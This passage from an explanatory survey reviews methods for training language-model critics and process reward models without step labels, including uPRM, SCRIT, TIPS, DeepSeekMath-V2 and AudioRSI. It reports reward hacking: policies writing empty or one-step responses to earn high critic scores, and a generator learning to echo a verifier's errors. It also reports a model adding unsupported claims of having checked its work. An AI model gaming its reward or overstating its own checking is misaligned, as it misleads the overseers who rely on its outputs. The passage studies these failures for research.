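uPRM helped more when the solver was weak. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing among 256 solutions instead of taking one raised average accuracy from 14.6% to 31.7%. A search that used uPRM to decide which partial solutions to continue beat majority voting by 6.9 points for the same model. With larger solvers, majority voting was a strong competitor and this search made results worse.

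### Training policies on uPRM's scores

A harder test of a critic is to train a policy on its scores. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen policies on MATH problems with PURE, which rewards a solution roughly according to its lowest step score. They compared rewards from known answers, from each PRM, and from each PRM together with known answers for 10% of the problems. The table averages the published accuracies over three test sets. An asterisk marks scores from the last saved checkpoint before reward hacking ruined at least one run.

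| Policy | Known answers | Supervised PRM | Supervised PRM + some answers | uPRM | uPRM + some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | no usable run | 47.2* | 48.6* | 48.2* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | no usable run | no usable run | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 46.5* | 47.3 | 47.2 |

Every policy learned to exploit the supervised PRM, even when known answers supplied part of the reward. They began to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the supervised PRM scored at about 0.65. With uPRM as the only reward, the two mathematical policies finished training without any sign of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B exploited uPRM after about 100 updates by writing one correct opening step and stopping. In one example, it introduced the two cases of an equation without solving either, and uPRM scored the response at 0.99.

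The starred scores show how well a policy performed before it collapsed, so getting 48.6 with Qwen2.5-7B requires stopping training in time. The collapse is easy to spot without an answer key because response length falls sharply, but the runs with known answers did not need to be stopped early.

The scores without asterisks are stronger evidence. uPRM's advantage over known answers was about four points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and under two for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But uPRM is built on a 14-billion-parameter model, so these smaller policies may have been learning from its greater knowledge. The experiment does not show that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy could have given itself the same reward.

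To find out why uPRM was harder to exploit, the researchers used it to relabel PRM800K, then trained another PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised training. With this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer earned reward for empty responses and instead wrote the complete solution as a single step. The labels therefore seem to affect the kind of hacking more than the training method does, though none of the three PRMs was safe from hacking by Qwen2.5-7B.

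### SCRIT gives the critic a worked solution during training

An earlier method, SCRIT, falls between uPRM and TIPS in its use of answers. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques, with answers from other models. A Qwen math model solved each problem using software tools, and a separate reward model accepted or rejected the result. People checked 100 of the accepted answers and found about 85% correct.

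SCRIT first collects solutions from seven models and sorts them by final answer. The critic then receives a flawed solution and a reference solution that has the accepted answer. It summarises the key ideas of the reference, checks the flawed solution step by step, identifies the first error and writes a correction. The same model then checks whether the correction is sound, without seeing the reference. About 51% of the 665,000 solutions got through this process, including 92% of those for grade-school problems but only 27% of those for olympiad problems. Finally, the model trains on 170,000 of the surviving critiques, with the references removed so that it learns to criticise solutions without them.

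Average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0 across PRM800K and the four parts of ProcessBench. Most of the gain came from ProcessBench, while the PRM800K score rose only from 23.7 to 24.6. These figures are not comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores, because Tang and colleagues accepted an error location one step away from the human label and also required a successful correction.

Most of the improvement came from the reference solutions. In a comparison on identical problems, training on critiques written without a reference brought F1 to 38.7, less than one point above the untrained model, while training on critiques written with one brought it to 45.1. Without the reference, the critic tended to approve whatever it read. A full worked solution gives the critic much more information about how the reasoning should go than a final answer alone.

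SCRIT also tests self-critique directly. When the model had to criticise and correct its own solutions, the share that ended up right rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. On a set of deliberately chosen wrong solutions, the share rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. Many of the model's own solutions were already right, which left less room for improvement, but the larger gain would be a poor guide to how well the model corrects its own mistakes.

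### TIPS rewards only the verdict on the whole solution

TIPS drops the reference solution and uses only the known outcome. The critic receives a problem and a solution divided into steps. It reasons in writing, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Fan and colleagues give it a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is not, regardless of the step labels.

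The step labels still improve, because training reinforces the entire response. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of the shirt solution that ends in $68, and five of them correctly predict that the answer is wrong. The average reward is 0.625. Each successful critique gets 0.375 more than the average, so training makes all of its text more likely, including the reasoning and the step labels. Each unsuccessful critique gets 0.625 less, so training makes its text less likely.

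On this one solution, a critique that marks step 2 as wrong earns the same reward as one that identifies the false tax in step 3. Over many solutions, though, training favours careful checking because it leads to correct predictions more often. A critic that wrongly rejects "The price is $60" will also reject it when the rest of the solution is sound and ends in $66, and so predict the wrong outcome.

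Fan and colleagues support this argument with a result from information theory. Let Y be the true step labels, D whether the final answer is right, R the model's internal state before it starts to reason, and Z its written reasoning. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the amount of information the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons. The second term, h(e), is the uncertainty that corresponds to the final verdict's error rate e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given R and every step label.

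The inequality follows in two stages. If the critic starts out unsure and usually ends up right, its reasoning must contain information about the outcome. If the step labels nearly settle the outcome, that information must also be about the steps. For example, suppose the critic starts with one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, as for a fair coin, and its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time. Its reasoning then leaves at most h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of that uncertainty. If knowing the step labels would leave 0.10 bits, the reasoning must add at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.43 bits of information about those labels.

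This guarantee is modest because the outcome has only two values, so the bound can't exceed one bit. Locating the first error in an eight-step solution takes about 3.2 bits if all nine possibilities (one for each step, plus no error) are equally likely. A critic could satisfy the bound by solving the problem itself, comparing answers and marking an arbitrary step as wrong. The theory explains why the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but experiments are needed to show that the critic finds the right one.

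Fan and colleagues name four conditions under which the effect should weaken:

1. The model can guess the outcome from surface features before it reasons, so H(D | R) is small.
2. Training fails to make the final verdicts accurate, so h(e) stays large.
3. Step labels do not settle whether the result is right, so H(D | Y, R) is large.
4. The model is too weak to turn what it knows into sound step-by-step reasoning. This condition lies outside the formula.

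They consider the third condition a minor problem in mathematics. The ProcessBench annotations give some reason to doubt this, since about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. On such problems, knowing that a step is wrong is not enough to tell whether the final answer is wrong.

### From 60.3 to 85.2 with 3,200 solutions

For the mathematical experiments, Fan and colleagues trained each model for one pass over 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, taken from the data Ding and colleagues had collected for SCAN. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 63.8 to 77.7 for the Instruct version. With the same Instruct model as the base, a PRM trained on SCAN's Monte Carlo labels scored 61.7, and implicit PRMs trained on 197,000 solutions scored no more than 45.3.

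Because the 25-point increase came from so little data, the model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned to apply it to checking, rather than learning much new mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking could solve 80% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, a difficult American competition, but it scored only 52.1 at checking grade-school solutions. Training raised that score to 89.5.

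Fan and colleagues tested whether better problem-solving could explain the gain by comparing the critics with other models on the AIME and a 2026 Harvard–MIT competition (HMMT). One comparison model was the Instruct version after ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

| Model | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT 2026 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
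| with training as a solver | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| with TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| with TIPS | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7 | 74.2 | 80.3 |

TIPS clearly improves checking without a comparable improvement in solving. However, the solver-trained model is a weaker control than it appears. Its AIME score rose by 2.5 points but its HMMT score fell by 3.1, so the training hardly made it a better solver, and it can't show whether real progress in solving also improves checking. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that it does. Models trained only to solve problems, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, located errors better than PRMs that output only scores, and accuracy in judging steps was positively correlated with success in solving. Both findings can hold if solving ability helps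 a critic and practice at checking helps it further.

Written reasoning was essential to the gains. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to output labels without reasoning, its F1 rose by only 0.7, from 47.5, and its accuracy on outcomes fell by 5.6 points. With reasoning, its F1 rose by 13.9. Without reasoning, the model gave almost the same response every time, so the responses in a group earned nearly equal rewards and training had little basis for favoring one over another.

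The method can fail, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on outcomes rose quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined, presumably because it learned to recognise wrong solutions without locating the error. A related model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

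Two doctoral-level annotators also read 60 of the trained Instruct model's critiques. The model had located the first error in 47 of them and explained it correctly in 38 of those 47. ProcessBench would still count the other nine, about one in five of the 47, as successes.

Training made the Thinking critic far better at locating errors but barely improved its choices among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and 78.1% of the problems had at least one right solution among the eight.

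*RefCritic* (2025) improved error-finding through judgments of whole solutions before TIPS did. It used two rewards and no explicit step labels. Its two critics averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench. Their critiques grew longer during training, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for one critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other.

### Smaller gains on agent tasks

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,905 records of agents at work. The critic had to find the first bad action in tasks such as answering questions (HotPotQA), general assistance (GAIA), calling software functions (BFCL) and conversing with users (τ²-Bench). The table shows the percentage of cases in which it succeeded, before and after training.

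| Critic | HotPotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

All three averages rose, but the best critic still located the first bad action less than half the time. The 8-billion-parameter critic's gain depends heavily on GAIA, and that critic got worse on HotPotQA. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to their third condition. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or stopped searching too soon. No recorded step is then clearly wrong, and the outcome gives little indication of which action to blame.

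### Are these critics better than human-trained ones?

In published results, TIPS scores far higher than a PRM trained on human labels, and uPRM scores lower than that PRM. But the base models differ so much that we can infer little about the labels from this ranking.

| Critic | Base model | Base model as a prompted judge, F1 | Outside information in training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
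| uPRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.2 | solutions only | 48.4 |
| Qwen team's PRM800K model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | human step labels | 56.5 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 3,200 known outcomes | 77.7 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 3,200 known outcomes | 85.2 |

Both Qwen3 models beat the human-trained PRM before any training as critics. They also write out their reasoning, while the human-trained PRM only outputs scores. TIPS's lead of nearly 29 points therefore reflects a newer model, written reasoning and a different kind of training. Isolating the value of human labels would require training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to reason about steps with PRM800K's labels as the reward, and comparing the result with TIPS.

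The supervised PRM with the same base model and solutions is a fair comparison for uPRM, but Gadetsky and colleagues compare the two only on best-of-8 and as rewards for a policy. They acknowledge that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors, but argue that usefulness in training matters more. Their reinforcement learning results partly support that view, since the supervised PRM collapsed sooner and more often.

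In both uPRM and TIPS, the critic trains itself, but the policy may be a different model. uPRM learned from GPT-4's solutions and then judged smaller Qwen policies. TIPS critics learned from solutions in an existing dataset and ranked outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither set of experiments tests whether a policy can improve by judging its own steps. *RL Tango* (2025) comes closer by alternately training a solver and a critic. The solver's reward is based partly on the critic's step verdicts and partly on known answers.

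## Can a model improve by training on its own critiques?

uPRM and TIPS show that a model can learn to judge steps without step labels. It is harder to show that a policy gets better at solving problems when its feedback comes from itself or from a copy of itself. Three teams have tried this, on proofs, on mathematics problems with short answers and on questions about sound recordings. All three policies improved, but part of each improvement came from information the model had not produced.

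### Learning to grade proofs from expert scores

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so training a model to write proofs requires a judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built one. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had one of DeepSeek's reasoning models write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0.

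A second DeepSeek model learned to reproduce these scores through reinforcement learning. This critic, which the team calls the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score. As long as it keeps to the required format, its reward is

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

A matching score earns 1. If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

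### Why the critiques needed checking

This reward does not depend on the issues the verifier lists. Suppose the experts and the verifier both give the shirt solution 0, but the verifier wrongly corrects the discount in step 1 to $25. The scores match, so the verifier earns the full reward and training reinforces the false correction. TIPS has the same weakness because its reward also depends only on the final verdict.

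To fix this, experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and another model learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the issues it lists are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every issue is real and the score fits them. The team calls this second check meta-verification and multiplies the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The analysis that invents a discount error now earns 0 instead of 1. The final verifier learned both to write critiques and to check them.

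With the second check in the reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Both quality figures come from the model that performs the second check. Since the verifier was trained to score well with that model, some of the rise may reflect what that model rates highly rather than better analyses. Shao and colleagues do not report expert grades for the two sets of analyses.

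Other evidence confirms that critics often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores critics of advanced proofs twice, once on the verdict alone and once on whether the reasons and the location of the error also match expert annotations. Under the stricter rule, the average share of flawed proofs that critics correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points. The best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of the flawed proofs for the right reasons.

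The second check does not catch missed errors, because its prompt requires the model to accept an analysis that reports no issues, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The first part of the reward penalises missed errors, but only when the proof has an expert score. Without one, the only protection is to read the proof again.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The team starts the policy, which it calls the generator, from the verifier's parameters and then trains it to write proofs. Before any training in self-assessment, when the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They do not say how often this happened, but the behavior resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured for errors in a model's own reply.

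The team therefore made self-assessment part of the generator's reward. Each response contains a proof and an analysis in the verifier's format, including a score. If the format is right,

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-analysis).

Accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores, and quality is the grade from the second check. The table uses an assumed quality grade of 1 throughout.

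| Verifier's score | Self-assigned score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that writes a completely wrong proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it labels the proof wrong and 0 if it labels it correct. Fixing the proof adds another 0.76, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

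These incentives work only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a serious gap in a proof and gives the proof a score of 1. The generator's reward is 0.76 if its self-critique identifies the gap and scores the proof 0, but 1.00 if it scores the proof as perfect. Because the correct criticism lowers its reward, the generator learns to repeat the verifier's mistake.

A policy can also practice by judging its own work. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), whenever the policy stops improving at the main task, training switches to a phase in which it evaluates its own attempts. The report credits this phase with faster convergence and better solutions.

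### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. At first people labelled these, with the verifier's analyses to help them. The team later automated the work with a rule that has three settings, n, m and k:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports an issue goes through m second checks, and stands if a majority of them uphold it.
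3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, that score becomes the label. If no reported issue survives the checks, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues do not give the values they used. The invented examples below use n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2.

| Proof | Scores in the eight analyses | Checks upholding each lowest-scoring analysis | Label |
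|---|---|---|---|
| A | five 1s, one 0.5, two 0s | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 0 |
| B | six 1s, two 0.5s | 1 of 5 and 0 of 5 | 1 |
| C | seven 1s, one 0 | 5 of 5 | none (discard or ask an expert) |

Most of the analyses of proof A find nothing wrong, so a majority vote would pass it, but the rule rejects it because two objections held up when checked. This helps explain why repeated checks were useful here even though voting over short judgments added almost nothing in *Hard2Verify*.

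Suppose each analysis has an independent 25% chance of finding a certain error, and the second checks always confirm the error when it is real. A majority of eight analyses will find the error only about 3% of the time, but at least two of the eight will find it 63% of the time. With 32 analyses, the chance that at least two find it rises above 99%, while a majority becomes even less likely. Failing a proof on two objections would normally cause many false alarms, which the second checks are meant to remove.

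As with voting, running the verifier more times cannot help with an error it never detects. The next verifier then trains on a flawed proof labelled as perfect, and such shared errors can grow from one round to the next.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. The only evidence that its labels agree with experts is one sentence reporting that quality checks found they "aligned well with expert judgments". The paper gives no agreement rate, sample size or breakdown by type of error.

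*ProofVerifier* (2026) also uses language models to label proofs, but it publishes how often human checkers agreed with the labels in each batch. Agreement ranged from 62% for one model's proofs of Putnam problems to 100% for another's proofs of olympiad problems. The project rejected batches with agreement of 62%, 80% and 87%, and accepted others at 92% or more. Each check covered only about 30 proofs, so these rates are rough, but they vary enough that a general assurance of good agreement is weak evidence about any particular set of labels.

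### One score for a whole proof

DeepSeekMath-V2 is often relevant to debates about process supervision because its verifier reads the reasoning rather than a final answer, but the policy's reward is a single score for the whole proof. The verifier may explain that a lemma on line 12 is false, but the policy's reward is only the resulting 0. Like outcome supervision, this penalises the proof's sound lines along with the false one.

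The written issues do help when the generator revises a proof. It receives its previous attempt with its own analysis and tries again. This resembles the revision rounds that Chen tested, except that DeepSeek's model had been trained to make accurate criticisms. The system is good evidence about self-critique but weak evidence about replacing human step labels, because it does not produce step labels and was not compared with a model trained on them.

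### Who graded the contest results?

For the hardest problems, the final generator wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 analyses in all. It then selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a new proof for each pair. It repeated this until one proof passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. People were involved only at the end, when experts graded the highest-scoring proof.

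| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025, 6 problems | experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | experts | 4 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% of the points |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | experts | ahead of DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
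| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | its own verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| Shortlist for the 2024 IMO, 31 problems | its own verifier | scores rise with more rounds of revision |

In the expert grading, both olympiad scores reach the gold-medal level, and the best human score on the same Putnam paper was 90. DeepSeek recruited the experts, so these are not official contest results, but the scores do not depend on the model's own judgment.

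The last two results rely on the verifier's scores. The generator was trained to satisfy earlier versions of this verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek's model by an unknown amount. On the shortlist, the proofs that the generator rated highest also got higher scores from the verifier. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator can assess proofs accurately, but the two models share an origin and may make the same mistakes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses this search procedure, with a 30-billion-parameter model, and a DeepSeek model grades its answers to IMO-ProofBench.

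The three contests also provide a small test of the self-critique. The experts judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of those problems had passed all 64 analyses. On the other four, they report that the generator "typically" identified the real flaws. This is encouraging, but the self-critique could have missed an error on only those four problems, and the model had already checked its work on them a very large number of times.

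It is unknown how much of the success came from training on self-critique. The team did not enter a version trained without any one of the self-analysis reward, the second check or the automatic labels, and the contest scores reflect both training and search. The system needs no answer key, but it relies on expert scores for proofs, expert grades for critiques, a human-written marking scheme, and human annotation in all but the last two rounds.

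### A model that compares its own steps

In process-based self-rewarding, the same model, with the same parameters, writes the individual steps of a solution and critiques them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted to fix an earlier method in which a model scored its own complete answers. That method had worked for following instructions but could make models worse at mathematics.

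They replaced scores with comparisons. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o's choices between two steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, while its scores for complete solutions agreed only 32% of the time. The test changed both the form of the judgment and the amount of text to judge, so it does not show which change improved agreement.

The model first needed examples of judging, which came from other models. The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K and used it to pick the best and worst candidates for the next step of a solution. OpenAI's o1 then compared each pair and explained its choice. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 agreed with the PRM and made the same choice when the order was reversed. This left about 4,200 pairs for training and 500 for testing. The model also trained on 28,889 worked solutions, which o1 had divided into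 steps.

After that, the model generated its own training data:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. It compares each candidate with the other five and counts the wins.
3. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a preference pair.
4. The solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the search goes back one step.

The model trains on the pairs, and the new version repeats the process. No step in these rounds uses a known answer. The training method is direct preference optimization, which lowers the following loss:

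loss = −log σ(β × [log r(best) − log r(worst)]).

Here r is the probability of a step under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed earlier version, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model rates "The tax is $6" as the best candidate after "The price is $60" and "The tax is $8" as the worst. Initially both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the $6 step and halves that of the $8 step, the loss falls to 0.22. If the model had preferred the $8 step, training with the same formula would have reinforced the wrong tax rule just as strongly.

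### Most of the gain came before self-rewarding

The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, and how often the model chose the right step in the 500 test pairs.

| Stage | 7B, problems (%) | 7B, judging (%) | 72B, problems (%) | 72B, judging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| After the starting data | 51.3 | 92.8 | 55.9 | 95.6 |
| Round 1 | 53.8 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 95.8 |
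| Round 2 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 59.3 | 95.2 |
| Round 3 | 55.7 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 95.6 |

The starting data raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15.2 points, and three rounds of self-rewarding added 4.4. The larger model gained 7.3 points from the starting data and 4.7 from self-rewarding. Starting from similar accuracy, the older method of scoring complete answers raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3.

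The averages give equal weight to sets of very different sizes. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, yet together they account for about 80% of the larger model's gain over the three rounds. On these two sets, it solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. On the other four sets, the larger model improved by an average of 1.3 points and the smaller one by 2.6. The improvement is probably real, since neither model's score fell on any of the six sets, but the averages overstate it.

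The models did not get better at judging as they got better at solving problems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe judging accuracy as rising, dipping and rising again as the model improves at mathematics. But the smaller model's rise from 91.6% to 92.2% is a difference of three pairs out of 500, and the larger model's final accuracy was the same as after training on the starting data. The 500 pairs are also ones on which o1 and the human-trained PRM agreed, which probably makes them easier than the pairs the model judges in its own solutions.

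The larger model also came to divide its solutions into fewer, longer steps. On MATH problems, its average number of steps per solution fell from 8.4 to 5.5 while its average step grew by 58%, so solutions stayed about the same length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's preferences as a judge are partly responsible. A judge that favours steps containing more work will train the policy to merge steps, which makes later verdicts less precise.

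Accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of resources and ended the experiment after the third round, so it is unknown how far the method could go. The outside information comes mostly at the beginning, from the human labels behind the PRM, o1's judgments and the worked solutions. After that, the model receives only new problems, 2,400 in total if no problem appears in more than one round.

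### AudioRSI adds self-critique to known answers

In *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, answers multiple-choice questions about recordings, such as what order several sounds occur in. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with reasoning and an answer. A copy of the model, instructed to judge the reasoning, listens to the same recording and compares the responses in pairs. A response scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

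The total reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is right) + (1 if the format is right) + (average result against the other seven responses).

Suppose two well-formatted responses both have the right answer. One wins six comparisons and ties the seventh, for an average of 0.93 and a total reward of 2.93. The other wins two and loses five, for a total of 2.29. Without self-critique, both would earn 2. A well-formatted response with a wrong answer can earn at most 2, even if it wins every comparison, so even a bad critic cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a right one in the same format.

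Self-critique matters most when all eight answers are right or all are wrong. The policy would learn nothing from equal rewards, so the critic's comparisons are used to give the answers different rewards. However, the critic judges complete lines of reasoning and, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, doesn't label individual steps.

Every 200 training steps, the current policy replaces the critic, on the assumption that a model that reasons better should also judge better. A safeguard blocks the replacement if the policy answers the questions in the current training batch less accurately than the old critic does. But a batch contains only eight questions, and the safeguard tests how well the model answers, not how well it judges. In process-based self-rewarding, the model's answers improved while its ability to judge stayed about the same.

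### A gain of 15 questions in 1,000

The main test is MMAU test-mini, a set of 1,000 questions about sounds, music and speech.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 74.6 |
| With self-critique, new critic every 50 steps | 74.6 |
| With self-critique, new critic every 100 steps | 75.6 |
| With self-critique, new critic every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| With self-critique, new critic every 500 steps | 76.0 |
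| With self-critique, new critic every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |
| With critiques from a frozen outside model | 75.1 |
| With self-critique against fixed responses by an outside model | 74.9 |

Under the same test conditions, the untrained model scored 65.2%. Known answers and the format reward account for 9.4 points of the improvement, and self-critique for another 1.5. With 1,000 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and each version was trained only once. The researchers also chose the interval of 200 steps by comparing results on this same test.

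Results on three other tests, where only that interval was tried, are fairer. Self-critique raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.5% on MMSU, from 54.5% to 55.9% on MMAU-Pro and from 60.9% to 64.0% on MMAR. Since accuracy rose on all three, self-critique probably helps a little.

The evidence for replacing the critic is weaker. Fan, Ren and colleagues argue that a critic has to improve with the policy, but that changing it too often makes the reward unstable. The results fit that account, but all the versions with self-critique score within 1.5 points of one another. The frozen judge was also a different model from the same base, so its lower score may be due to its ability rather than to being frozen.

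The source of the gain is also uncertain. Any signal that scores equally correct responses differently gives the policy something to learn from, and Fan, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from the benefit of judging the reasoning well. A training run that broke ties by a simple rule, such as preferring the longer response, would have helped to distinguish the two.

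They tested the critic's judgment directly on only four pairs of responses. Three annotators agreed with it every time, but in three of the four pairs only one response had the right answer, so a critic that checked only the answers would have done almost as well. In a larger check, GPT-4o Audio preferred AudioRSI's reasoning to that of the model trained on answers and format in 74.7% of comparisons. But GPT-4o Audio is much worse at the task than either model (its reported MMAU score is 62.5%) and may favour confident wording.

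The policy seems to have learned such wording. Phrases that justify the chosen answer appeared in 22.2% of its responses, compared with 3.5% after training without self-critique. When asked how often a word occurs in a recording, the model gave the right number and then added, "I have carefully listened to the entire audio and confirmed this count." This gives no evidence for the answer, but a critic could easily mistake it for careful reasoning.

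AudioRSI still depends on outside information throughout training. Known answers supply most of the useful reward and determine when a new critic can replace the old one. The recording provides another check, since the critic can reject a response that mentions a train when none is audible. The team did not train a version on self-critique alone, so the experiment shows what self-critique can add to known answers, but not whether it could work without them.

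## How do self-evaluation errors compound, and what limits them?

DeepSeekMath-V2, process-based self-rewarding and AudioRSI all used some outside information. A critic's errors can grow more when training runs longer or uses less outside information. Small error rates add up over the steps of a solution. Mistakes that the critic and policy share carry over from one round to the next. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the critic overrates. These problems have different remedies, so a safeguard against one may not help with another.

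### Small error rates add up within a solution

A critic that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will pass 85% of flawless eight-step solutions, but only 67% (0.98²⁰) of those with 20 steps and 13% of those with 100. To pass 95% of flawless 20-step solutions, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of correct steps. GPT-5, the best critic on the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, wrongly flagged 5.7%. At that rate, it would pass only 31% of flawless 20-step proofs.

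These figures are probably too pessimistic because they treat the steps as independent. A critic that misreads a problem may wrongly object to many steps in one solution and to none in the next. When objections cluster this way, more flawless solutions pass without any objection at the same overall rate of false objections.

False alarms also penalise solutions with more steps. A policy that divides the same work into eight steps instead of 20 raises its chance of having no steps flagged from 67% to 85%, without reasoning any better.

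The same arithmetic applies to the policy's own errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use it to decide how often an outside check should interrupt a long task. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability p^L. The longest run that keeps this probability at or above a target τ is

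L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and a target of one half, L* is 13, so a 100-step task needs eight checks. If each check repairs faulty work 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check fails is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end would fail at most 1.0% of the time if it could repair 100 steps of faulty work as reliably as 13. That is unlikely when a critic has to find the error first, and a final check comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong file.

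### Shared misses survive every round

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a policy's solutions are flawed. The critic passes 95% of the sound solutions and 30% of the flawed ones, and the team retrains the policy on whatever passes. Out of 100 solutions, 57 sound and 12 flawed ones pass, so 17.4% of the kept solutions are flawed. Assume also that the retrained policy reproduces this mix, so 17.4% of its new solutions are flawed, with the same kinds of flaw as before.

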